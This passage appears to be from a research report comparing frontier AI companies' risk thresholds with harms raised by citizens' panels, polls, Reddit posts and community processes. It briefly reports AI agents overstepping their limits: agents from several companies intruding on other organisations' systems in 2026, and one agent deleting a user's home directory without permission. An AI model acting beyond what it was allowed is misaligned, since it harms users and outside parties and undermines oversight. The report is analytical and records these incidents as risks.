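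A panel's final list may be milder than the opinions its members arrived with, and milder than those of people who never attended. Members may learn that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may absorb the outlook of organisers who work on AI. Comparing a panel with an opinion poll therefore means comparing people who have learned different amounts about the subject.

### What people told governments

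Unlike these processes, the one-day stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh drew many of its participants from organisations with an interest in AI. Participants discussed how Scotland and the UK should build, fund and scrutinise AI. They called for a permanent citizens' assembly, sustained investment in skills and long-term funding for infrastructure. The University of Edinburgh reports that they also wanted a trust to share the benefits of any new commercial data centre in Scotland with the people living near it.

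Their most detailed demands concerned health. They wanted private companies to show a public benefit before using data from the National Health Service in Scotland, and they wanted the UK government to clarify who is legally responsible when an AI-informed decision harms a patient. These are practical demands from people who may have to run such systems. They have little to do with a frontier safety framework, because a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and a hospital using it could still not know who is liable for a missed tumour.

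California's government took a more open approach. From 7 May to 2 July, anyone in the state could answer its questionnaire for Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) about how AI could affect the job market and their own work. They could also suggest what the government should do. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) described a second phase, in which a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would discuss the ideas in live forums.

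The answers went well beyond work. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the strongest support was for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, a rare example of the public asking for something close to a release condition. Another wanted companies to "open up their black box".

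The organisers' question usually determines the answers, but when Californians who came to talk about jobs could propose ideas, they also raised accountability and data centres. Participants chose to take part, so their priorities may not match those of Californians overall. A July 2026 survey by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) suggests that their concern about data centres is shared more widely. Majorities opposed data centres in their area and worried about the centres' environmental impact. CalMatters puts the share with that worry at 63%.

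In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries made 23 recommendations on democratic life after three months of deliberation. They discussed AI alongside social media, the integrity of information and dependence on foreign technology, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*.

In the United States, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covered Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. It involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado in October 2025. The law applies to predictive systems, not generative AI, so even perfect testing of chatbots would not address most of the harms on the agenda.

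### The lists side by side

The table below compares these demands with the companies' agendas. The two company columns draw on the release rules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and on the counts of published research in earlier sections. "Not counted" means those counts did not cover the subject, so companies may still be working on it.

| Harm | Company release tests | Company research | Public processes |
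|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Thresholds at all three companies | Internal tests, few published papers | Rare: the People's Panel raised weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattacks | Thresholds at OpenAI and Google | Extensive tests, mostly in safety reports | Common: the top worry in the Swiss survey |
| AI self-improvement | Thresholds at all three | Not counted | Almost absent, apart from general worry about pace |
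| Loss of control | Threshold at Anthropic, lower tier at Google, research only at OpenAI | A great deal on alignment, little on controlling a misaligned model | Common in surveys, faint in proposals |
| Manipulation | Critical level at Google only | Little: 6 papers on flattery and persuasion | Indirect, through social media and profiling |
| Deepfakes and false information | No separate threshold | Little: 8 papers on misinformation | Common: 77% very worried in the Swiss survey |
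| Privacy | No threshold | Not counted | Common: the top policy priority in the Swiss survey |
| Jobs | No threshold | Not counted | Very common |
| Overreliance | No threshold | Little on addiction or lost skills | Occasional: Swiss proposals on dependency, and the 2023 OpenAI process |
| Children's welfare | OpenAI tests replies to under-18s, without a framework threshold | Little on relationships with chatbots | Occasional in panels, strong in opinion research |
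| Concentration of power | No threshold | Not counted | Occasional: the People's Panel wanted more on technologists' power |
| Environment | No threshold | Not counted | Common in California, minor in Switzerland |
| Weak regulation | Outside what a model test can measure | Not counted | Nearly universal |

Companies and the public overlap most clearly in their concern about cyberattacks. In the Swiss survey, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking. But the companies and the public focus on different kinds of attack. OpenAI tests whether a model can break into a well-defended network, while the Swiss participants proposed teaching people from childhood on how to avoid scams and devoting more resources to fighting cybercrime. A safeguard against the most advanced attacks could do little to prevent ordinary fraud.

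The largest gap in the other direction concerns AI that speeds up AI research. All three companies have a threshold for it, but the public almost never raises it. The Swiss participants came closest when they wrote that AI was developing perhaps too rapidly for politics to keep up. People have no everyday experience of automated research, and it would lead to injury only through several intermediate steps. Public silence is a poor reason to drop such a risk, because people can want a danger managed without thinking to raise it.

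The public's lists also differ from what researchers in AI ethics might expect. In the Swiss survey, biased or unfair decisions ranked last of the six worries, below job losses (59%) and AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable (63%), though they still worried half of respondents. Discrimination will tend to rank low in a general survey if most respondents don't expect to suffer from it.

Concern about weak regulation is the hardest to fit into a company's safety agenda because it is about who makes the decisions. An extra evaluation might make a model safer, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the company checking its own work. In Switzerland, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, and only 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop and use it responsibly. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose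 the Swiss government and 6% chose the companies.

The companies could fairly respond that several of these demands are outside their control. OpenAI cannot create a federal office in Bern or reform unemployment insurance. But disclosure, privacy and how a chatbot interacts with children depend heavily on a company's own choices.

### Does the public fear only present harms?

The companies' thresholds all concern large harms that a test could trace to a capability of the model. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths, far below extinction, and its cyber threshold concerns attacks that its released models can already help with. The popular account of this disagreement, that companies fear extinction while the public fears present harms, is therefore at best half right about the companies.

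The account fits the public less well. Swiss respondents were slightly more likely to worry about uncontrollable AI than about job losses. When they chose up to two priorities for national policy, 21.3% of the answers went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9.1% to preventing unemployment. Americans gave the two similar priority in a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

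Worry about pace is similarly widespread. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same poll 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Only about half considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Because each poll worded the question differently, their agreement is more convincing, but the exact figure is less certain.

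These opinions are not limited to people who avoid AI. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that more Americans were using chatbots, but that views of AI and its pace leaned negative, even among younger adults.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Six months earlier, seven in ten had expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These results don't show which fear is greater, because one measures concern and the other expectation, but they make it hard to argue that the public thinks only technologists worry about catastrophe.

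Agreeing with a pollster is easy, however, and people behave differently when they have to choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message about three times on average. A message scored zero if people picked it as the most compelling about as often as the least.

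Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Inequality, mental health and existential risk scored poorly. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health score depended heavily on one unpopular message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme averaged about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can lower the average a lot, and this could also have happened with the messages about extinction.

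Trippenbach and colleagues want their research to help mobilise the public in favour of regulation. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot. In their earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 69% of parents worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about a friendship.

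But the test measured which messages persuade people to act, not how worried they are. The same paper cites polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. That is about the same as the shares in the five-country survey who worried about AI's effects on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). In its focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

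AI as a whole also ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when people in the five countries considered the most important problems. This helps explain why a fear can be widespread in polls but almost missing from an assembly's proposals. Assembly members have to propose actions, and while most people can picture a retraining fund, far fewer could describe a safeguard against a model that evades human control. In Switzerland, this worry remained only in the preamble, as a general call to limit AI's autonomy.

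The message test may also be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues ran it before the 2026 incidents, described by Hendrix, in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Newspaper reports of such incidents have made loss of control a less abstract subject. Nobody has repeated the test since, so it is unclear whether warnings about catastrophe have become more persuasive.

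The ethics camp's complaint about talk of catastrophe implies that fear of catastrophe competes with concern about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater of the two.

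This is good evidence against the idea that when the public worries more about one AI risk, it worries less about others. But an experiment with headlines can't show what months of coverage would do. The ethics camp's complaint was also mainly about officials and funders, who, unlike readers of headlines, have to divide a budget.

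## People missing from both company and public lists

The expert studies and public consultations described so far often leave out the same people. In the Delphi study, 211 of the 272 experts gave their region. Of these, 79% came from North America or Europe, while three people came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. Saeri and colleagues report that 68% of the experts were men, but they give no figures for age, disability or language.

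The University College London survey was available only in English, and 81% of respondents were men. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 714 people working in low- and middle-income countries, but 60% were in China or India, and fewer than 300 were in the other 45 countries. The make-up of a sample can change the results. Bias was the main worry for 8% of the women and 4% of the men. If half the sample had been women, the overall figure would have been about 6%, which would have moved bias from eighth place to fifth, assuming the other worries stayed the same.

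Public samples have similar gaps. Nobody under 18 took part in the 2023 exercise with OpenAI, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023). *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey comparing the opinions of AI practitioners and the public, also excluded under-18s. It was only in English and did not reach rural communities with little access to technology, and most of its respondents were European millennials. The reasons for these gaps are often practical, such as the difficulty of getting ethical approval for research on children.

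### Harms to four missing groups

Adults usually speak for children and teenagers in these processes. Parents may know that a child confides in a chatbot, but they are less likely to see the fake sexual images that pupils make of one another. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes evidence it heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. Its witnesses were mostly professionals, including academics, lawyers, campaigners and company representatives.

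One documented harm to people in poorer countries is stereotyping that outsiders fail to recognise. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) surveyed people in India and warns that evaluations can underestimate harm if they leave such communities out. An American who has never encountered caste prejudice might mark a model's caste insult as harmless, and the model would then pass the test. India at least has many AI researchers who can collect examples of such stereotypes, while a poorer country may have very few.

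Language adds to the problem, because a model that recognises abuse in English may miss it in Hindi. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) compares language models' ratings of toxicity and ableism (prejudice against disabled people) in comments with ratings by disabled people in the United States and India. The researchers collected 2,000 assessments of English comments and 1,200 of Hindi ones.

Workers who label training data or moderate content read abusive material so that other people don't have to. Researchers who ask volunteers to do similar work treat it as a hazard. One study of harmful chatbot answers, described below, limited sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let volunteers skip categories they found distressing. Full-time workers may face the same material all day, though these precautions don't show how often they suffer from it. The Delphi study's definition of toxic content covers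 only users' exposure, but its definition of inequality mentions exploitative relationships between workers and employers, which could include labellers' pay and conditions. In the London survey, 1.1% of researchers named training data as their main worry, a category that combined labelling with copyright and other problems.

Disabled people are heavy users of chatbots. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises research on blind people who use models to describe images and autistic workers who rely on them for help with communication. It also cites evidence that a GPT-based résumé-screening system marked applicants down for disability-related credentials. Applicants rejected this way would probably never find out why.

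*DisaBench*, by three Microsoft researchers (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), tested for harms like these. One model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another user, who felt unsafe leaving the house, asked for everything that could go wrong and got a full list, which could make the fear worse. About one in seven ordinary prompts, not meant to provoke the model, produced a harmful answer. Across all prompts, the rate was 37% for those about vision and 18% for those about neurodiversity and learning.

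These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to probe suspected weaknesses. The three models they tested, from Meta, xAI and Microsoft, are also no longer among the most capable. But the egg example is convincing without any statistics. The request was polite, the answer contained no slur, and a standard toxicity filter would not have flagged it.

The table below compares these harms with the lists in earlier sections.

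| Group and harm | Company lists | Public lists |
|---|---|---|
| Children and teenagers: fake sexual images | No separate threshold, though OpenAI tests other harms to under-18s | Deepfakes are a common worry, but the worry is mostly adults' |
| People in poorer countries and speakers of other languages: stereotypes and abuse that tests miss | No threshold | Bias came last of six worries in the Swiss survey |
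| Data workers: distress from abusive material | No threshold | No specific demand, though the People's Panel worried about jobs getting worse |
| Disabled people: dangerous advice and unfair screening | No threshold, though Microsoft researchers have built a test | No specific demand, and accessibility ranked near the bottom in the 2023 exercise |

### Why a representative sample can still drop a concern

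A sample that mirrors the population gives a small group a small share of the votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a survey like the 2023 exercise, and ten of them are blind. All ten always choose a statement about giving blind people safe advice. The other 990 choose it 30% of the time, because they have never needed such advice. Its overall win rate is:

(10 × 100% + 990 × 30%) / 1,000 = 30.7%

Without the ten blind voters, the statement would have won 30% of its contests, and their unanimous support adds less than one percentage point. On the same assumptions, blind people would have to make up 29% of the voters for the statement to win half its contests, and 47% for it to match the fifth-placed statement in the 2023 exercise.

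This would be reasonable if the harm were trivial, but votes don't record how badly people suffer. Suppose a harm costs each of the ten people $5,000 a year ($50,000 in total), while a nuisance costs each of the other 990 people $20 ($19,800 in total). If everyone votes for the problem that affects them, the nuisance wins 990 to 10. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) criticises work on "AI for social good" for often taking a utilitarian outlook that puts the majority's needs before those of marginalised people. In this example, however, a utilitarian who wanted to reduce total harm would also reject the vote's result.

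The 2023 results fit this pattern. The category covering access to AI and who is affected by it ranked 14th of 15. Child safety was part of a broader category on ethics and behaviour, which ranked 11th. The organisers heard from a visually impaired participant who relied heavily on AI and wanted companies to develop it "ethically and responsibly", but one comment could do little to change a ranking based on votes. The low rankings could also mean that voters judged other subjects more urgent.

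Expert lists can leave out the same concerns because they also depend partly on how many people are affected. On the Delphi study's severity scale, a privacy breach that exposes up to 1,000 identifiable people is "minor", the second-lowest of five levels. Fewer than 100 deaths counts as "substantial", the middle level. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is higher still, so a harm confined to a small group is unlikely to reach the top of either list.

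Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.3 billion people, about 16% of the world's population, are disabled. But their needs vary widely, and few of them share any one problem, such as cooking without sight. In a vote, "disability" might do fairly well as a general concern even if every specific harm failed.

People who belong to several disadvantaged groups can also be missing from a sample that looks diverse. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), a summary of research funded by the European Union, warns that assemblies often overlook barriers created by combinations of race, gender, class, disability and migration status. If one person in ten is a migrant and one in seven is disabled, and the two are unrelated, about one in 70 is both. A 90-person assembly with the right number of migrants and disabled people would then have, on average, only about one member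 who is both.

### Processes for particular communities

Some organisers avoid these problems by holding separate discussions for people who would be outvoted in a general sample. An early example in AI was STELA, which Google DeepMind ran from December 2022 to March 2023. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight online focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each group met for 90 minutes, and participants received $150.

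Experts on offensive speech listed themes for each community. The researchers then used one chatbot to provoke another in hundreds of conversations on each theme, and chose examples that were neither harmless nor obviously hateful. Participants rated these examples, discussed them with a moderator and rated them again. The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules for chatbots, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

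Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with the ones developers had published for Claude, Llama 2 and Sparrow, an experimental DeepMind chatbot. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the entries in the communities' list, compared with 4% in Sparrow's and none in the other two. Avoiding harm accounted for 11%, against 31% to 73% in the developers' lists. Participants also wanted chatbots to give sources and context and to sound less certain. In one example, a chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers. A participant replied that the answer had left out how states "don't provide the same services to black schools".

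This is good evidence that people who experience prejudice can add detail that a general rule against harm lacks. It is weaker evidence about which AI risks matter most to them. None of the communities' rules concerned existential risk, but the examples were about offensive speech and gave participants little reason to mention it. *CALMA* (2025), which proposes another participatory method, notes that STELA relied on themes and dialogues its researchers had selected. Participants had some influence, because the researchers asked each community in the first session what was missing and used the answers to prepare the second.

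Each community had only nine to 12 participants, all of whom spoke fluent English and lived in the United States. The researchers lost some of the original detail when they combined similar rules from different groups. Bergman and colleagues leave open whether rules written this way reduce harm better than developers' own. Their outside experts found some tension between participants' preferences and human rights or legal standards, so they caution against relying on public input alone.

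Later projects have built tests instead of writing rules. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots that combines data from community members with the judgement of specialists. DisaBench gives the people affected more say in defining harm. More than 100 disabled people attended five one-hour online workshops, and disabled contributors could in effect veto any category they didn't recognise as a harm. Participants also identified ways to expose a model's biases, such as asking a question from an employer's point of view. The resulting test has 175 prompts covering 12 categories of harm.

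This project also drew on a limited range of people. The researchers recruited workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, so the workshops probably included few people without jobs. The four people who labelled the answers had experience of mobility problems, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision. None had experience of deafness, although the test includes prompts about hearing.

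Community assemblies are another attempt to give affected people more time and more control over the questions. The European project described by CORDIS has designed three pilots, none specifically about AI. In Colchester, England, affected communities helped set the agenda for an assembly that finished in early 2026. Another pilot brings together people across Europe who are deeply affected by housing insecurity, so they can deliberate without being outnumbered by people with more secure housing. The researchers recommend help with childcare, transport and digital skills, because some people couldn't take part otherwise.

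The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by groups including the Youth AI Governance Forum and Ugandan Women in AI, wants community assemblies to inform international AI policy. The idea is promising but has few results so far. In September 2026 the campaign was still designing a toolkit for the assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington.

### Can any process include everyone?

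One objection is that no process can include everyone, because any group can be divided into smaller ones and each new assembly costs money and delays a decision. DisaBench partly supports this objection. Pairs of labellers disagreed about whether an answer was harmful in 27% of cases, and agreement was especially poor on answers that expressed pity. Each labeller also tended to give the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience of disability. A company that consulted one blind person and one wheelchair user would still not know what disabled people in general thought.

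Organisers can look for a particular harm without including everyone if they choose people by exposure, meaning how likely they are to have encountered it. A random group of 40 will usually miss a harm that only 1% of people have experienced, but 40 people recruited because they use the relevant product or do the relevant job could include many who have. To study advice for blind people, organisers could recruit through organisations for the blind. To study distress among moderators, they could recruit through employers, though moderators might speak more freely if a union or charity did the recruiting.

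This approach works best when somebody already suspects a harm, but the parliamentary committee found that people are often unaware that AI is making or influencing decisions about them. Organisers can therefore recruit people exposed to a system without waiting for complaints. For example, they could invite job applicants whose résumés an AI had screened and compare the outcomes for those with and without a disability. Prisoners, whom AI may also profile, would need separate recruitment because a lottery of home addresses can't reach them.

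A group of people chosen because they are likely to have suffered a harm can't show how common it is. Measuring that takes a larger survey or data from the company. But the group can explain how the harm happens in enough detail for somebody to count it, which is difficult for a general sample whose members have never seen it. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) argues that if developers decide a model's purpose beforehand, the process will be participatory "in name only". For example, moderators might want a different way of filtering content, but they would have no chance to propose it if they were only invited to comment on the existing one.

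## Does public input find risks that experts missed?

Members of the public occasionally identify risks that experts missed, mostly harms to individual users that experts had described only in general terms. More often, the public gives a familiar risk more weight than experts do. People who live with a harm can also describe it in detail, though a company's safety staff may already know about it.

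### Five tests of a public list

To say that a public process "finds" risks could mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

- Novelty: the concern was absent from experts' lists when the public raised it.
- Coverage: the process finds a large share of the risks already known. If experts list 24 risks and the public raises 18 of them, coverage is 75%.
- Accuracy: a large share of the public's concerns prove real.
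- Lead time: the public raises a risk well before experts or companies start to measure it.
- Repeatability: a second group, recruited and questioned in the same way, produces a similar list.

A process that passes one test can still fail another. A panel that listed 500 fears would probably have excellent coverage but poor accuracy. Two panels could produce almost identical lists simply because the organisers gave them the same leaflet.

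Whether a public concern counts as new depends heavily on which expert list it is compared with. The Delphi study described earlier used 24 broad groups of risks, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may hide important distinctions. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into 69 sub-categories, using comments from experts and the public and a database of more than 1,500 incidents. A specific complaint could therefore seem new compared with the Delphi list but already appear in the taxonomy. The taxonomy deliberately covers near-term harms, so the risk of human extinction might seem new compared with it. A fair test would check several lists and the research literature, and count a concern as new only if it appeared in none of them.

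Coverage has a different weakness, because using it means assuming that the experts' list is correct. If a panel leaves out one of the 24 risks, it may have missed a real danger, or that risk may never materialise.

Accuracy is the hardest test to apply to public concerns. One check is to compare them with harms that have already occurred. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most arose from the way somebody used a system and harmed people other than the user. But the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of critical thinking would be unlikely to appear, however serious it was. If a public concern matches no reported incident, it may be mistaken, or the harm may be too slow for anyone to report.

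### Estimating what two panels both missed

Researchers can estimate how many concerns two panels have both overlooked by using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one panel raises 30 concerns. A second panel, working separately, raises 24, and 18 of these are also on the first panel's list. The first panel has therefore found 18 of the second panel's 24 concerns, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the concerns there are to find, its 30 concerns make up 75% of the total. The estimated total is:

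30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the panels found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different concerns, so about four remain.

This method works only if the panels are independent, meaning that the first panel raising a concern doesn't make the second more likely to raise it. Every concern must also have a similar chance of coming up. In practice, both panels tend to raise the most vivid concerns, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. The set of risks must also stay the same between the two panels, which is a strong assumption when companies release new models every few months. The method also can't count a risk that nobody on either panel could have thought of.

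The estimate also depends on which concerns an analyst judges to be the same, and small changes in those judgments affect the result. Matching only 15 concerns would raise the estimated total to 48, with nine still missing, while matching 20 would lower it to 36, with two missing.

Shared briefing materials violate the assumption that the panels are independent. Suppose that ten of the 18 shared concerns came from a leaflet that both panels had read. Without those ten, the first panel raised 20 concerns and the second raised 14, with eight in common. The estimate for concerns outside the leaflet is 20 × 14 / 8 = 35, which makes 45 with the leaflet's ten. Nine concerns are then missing rather than four, so the leaflet made the panels look more thorough than they were.

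*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) includes enough detail to try the method on real answers. The researchers asked 119 people in the European Union to write a short story about the damage generative AI could do to the news within five years. The writers were 35 news consumers, 41 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 43 technology developers, the study's term for people who worked in information technology. The researchers sorted the harms into 50 types and recorded which groups raised each one. Consumers raised 33 types, developers 30 and creators 26. The table applies the formula to each pair of groups, then shows how many types the remaining group added.

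| Pair of groups | Types in common | Types found by the pair | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Added by the third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers and developers | 17 | 46 | 58 | 12 | 4 |
| Consumers and creators | 14 | 45 | 61 | 16 | 5 |
| Creators and developers | 17 | 39 | 46 | 7 | 11 |

The last row shows how the method can fail. An analyst using only the creators' and developers' answers would have estimated a total of 46 types, but the three groups together found 50. Creators and developers named many of the same problems with the quality of journalism, such as clickbait and a lack of fact-checking, which made their lists look nearly complete. News consumers added 11 types that neither group had raised, including mental harm, media fatigue and disorientation from too many sources.

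This is modest evidence that people without a professional interest in a technology notice different things about it. The consumers were the smallest of the three groups and added the most. But Kieslich and colleagues told each group to make the main character someone like themselves, so part of the difference came from the instructions. Some types may come from a single story, and the count doesn't measure how serious each type is.

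All three groups read the same description of generative AI, which named accuracy, attribution and bias as limitations, and all three then raised accuracy and bias. When those three topics are removed, the estimated number of missing types for consumers and developers rises only from 12 to 13. The groups had also all been exposed to newspapers and films, an influence that organisers cannot remove.

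Chatbots are a newer source of overlap. The researchers discarded 17 stories that showed several signs of AI authorship or hurried work. If members of two panels ask the same chatbot for ideas, they will submit similar concerns, and the organisers will mistake this for public agreement.

### What people say when nobody asks

The largest collection of public concerns about AI came from Reddit posts rather than from study participants. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.7 million posts written in 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. The team, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts describing harm from AI or distress about it. The model summarised each of these posts, extracted its main ideas, merged similar ideas and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 sub-categories.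 The researchers deliberately gave it no expert list to start from.

They then compared the result with the same 24 risks that the Delphi study used. Their categories fully covered 13 of these (54%), partly covered eight and missed three, so 88% were at least partly covered. The missing risks were abstract ones such as the centralisation of power and the welfare of AI systems. As an example of partial coverage, the Reddit categories included cyberattacks but not the development of weapons. A few people had written about these subjects, but not enough for separate categories.

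Reddit is a poor source for finding society-wide harms because more than 70% of the posts described harm to the writer. People find it difficult to connect their own lives with the concentration of power or with emissions from a data centre. Organised consultations have done better, since both the Californians and the People's Panel raised harms of this kind.

The study's strongest candidate for a risk that experts missed is grief over AI companions that a company has changed or withdrawn. About 8,500 posts (1.5% of the total) fell into this category, and Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any of the expert lists they reviewed. One user wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, "My grief lives in a little corner of my heart". Others rejected the idea of an AI friend but missed the tone of an older model that had felt like a safe place to experiment.

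Experts had already described this grief, but no general list of AI risks had a heading for it. Rowe and colleagues cite earlier work by De Freitas and Cohen on the distress that users of companion apps can feel when the service changes. The Reddit posts would still have been useful to a company that works from such lists.

The posts were also useful because they showed the effects within days. They surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, then retired it permanently in February 2026, and the posts surged again. The August posts appeared after the first withdrawal had begun to cause harm, so they gave no advance warning of it, but they did give about six months' warning before the second.

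Several other findings were more specific than the expert lists. The 24-risk list has one broad entry for privacy, but the posts covered four separate concerns: leaks of personal details, leaks of business secrets, the use of personal data in training without consent, and surveillance. These call for different remedies. Someone who fears that a chatbot has kept a deleted conversation needs a clear rule on deletion, while someone whose training opt-out resets after every update needs a setting that lasts. Other users had seen AI agents act without permission, including one whose agent deleted an entire home directory. Posts about such agents rose steeply in early 2026.

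The numbers are rough. Two researchers checked a sample and found that only 70% of the posts the model had selected were about AI harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts would be irrelevant, although later sorting removed some of these. The two researchers agreed with each other only 72% of the time on whether the model had sorted posts correctly. User frustration was by far the largest category, at 45% of posts, and much of it was with routine faults. Reddit's users are also younger, more American, and more often male and highly educated than the public.

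A person's report of grief is good evidence that they are grieving, but someone terrified that the police will read their old chats may be worrying about something that will never happen. Rowe and colleagues leave it to future research to establish whether users' anxieties reliably predict harm. They also suggest comparing lists that different language models produce from the same posts, which would show how much their own list depends on the model used.

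These findings don't test whether deliberation works, because nobody recruited the Reddit users, asked them a question or gave them evidence to weigh. Their posts are an alternative to structured public input. Collecting them is cheaper and faster than running an assembly, and no organiser has narrowed the subject. But a company can't ask the writers what they meant, and the writers never have to choose between problems. The posts would make a good second panel for the estimate described above, because their writers never saw an assembly's briefing.

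### What people notice when asked

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled study that measured coverage directly. It surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 situations, many based on real incidents, to illustrate 12 ways generative AI fails, and eight specialists checked them. Each participant saw one situation, such as asking Waso for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. Half also learned what had gone wrong, while the rest had to suggest something that could go wrong.

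People asked to suggest a failure mostly named faults they could see in an answer. About 28% described an unsatisfactory answer, and 27% described a hallucination, in which a model invents facts. They rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect and use data, although both were among the researchers' 12 failures and are common in reported incidents. People who did not use AI were more likely to mention data collection, and some may have avoided AI because of it.

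Developers, too, tend to overlook malicious use. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared risks that developers listed in their models' documentation, risks that researchers had described, and harms recorded in a public incident database. Malicious use accounted for over 22% of the recorded harms and 17% of the researchers' risks, but only 4% of the developers'. These developers published many kinds of models, so the 4% figure does not describe the frontier companies, which do test for some forms of misuse.

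The public may seem to overlook malicious uses of AI because of how organisers ask about risks. In the Swiss survey described earlier, most respondents were very worried about malicious uses when these appeared on a list. The American participants had to raise the subject themselves, usually while imagining that they were the chatbot's user, and few people imagine using a chatbot to commit a crime. An organiser who uses only a fixed list could therefore overestimate public concern about misuse, and one who uses only an open question could underestimate it.

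Concrete situations also broadened the answers. When asked about AI's impact in general, the participants who saw downsides mostly named job losses (13% of all answers), environmental damage (12%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10%). When given a concrete situation, people named bodily injury, legal trouble, lost money and punishment at work. They also tended to name the same dangers whether or not they knew what had gone wrong. An assembly that starts by asking what worries people about AI will probably hear about jobs. It might learn more by asking what could go wrong in a specific setting, such as a pharmacy.

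The study tested each version of each situation on only about 20 participants. Also, 85% of the sample had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey, so the study is better evidence about regular users than about everyone else.

For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to choose a task that AI might transform, then imagine the effects of building that application and of never building it. Participants had to consider both deliberate misuse and failure. For misuse and other unintended effects, 13% described manipulation, 12% misinformation, 12% mental harm and 6% human extinction. About 5% foresaw a loss of trust in institutions, such as patients losing confidence in doctors after an AI's mistake. Mun and colleagues present this as an addition to experts' lists, though they also found some overlap between the public's concerns and the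 experts'.

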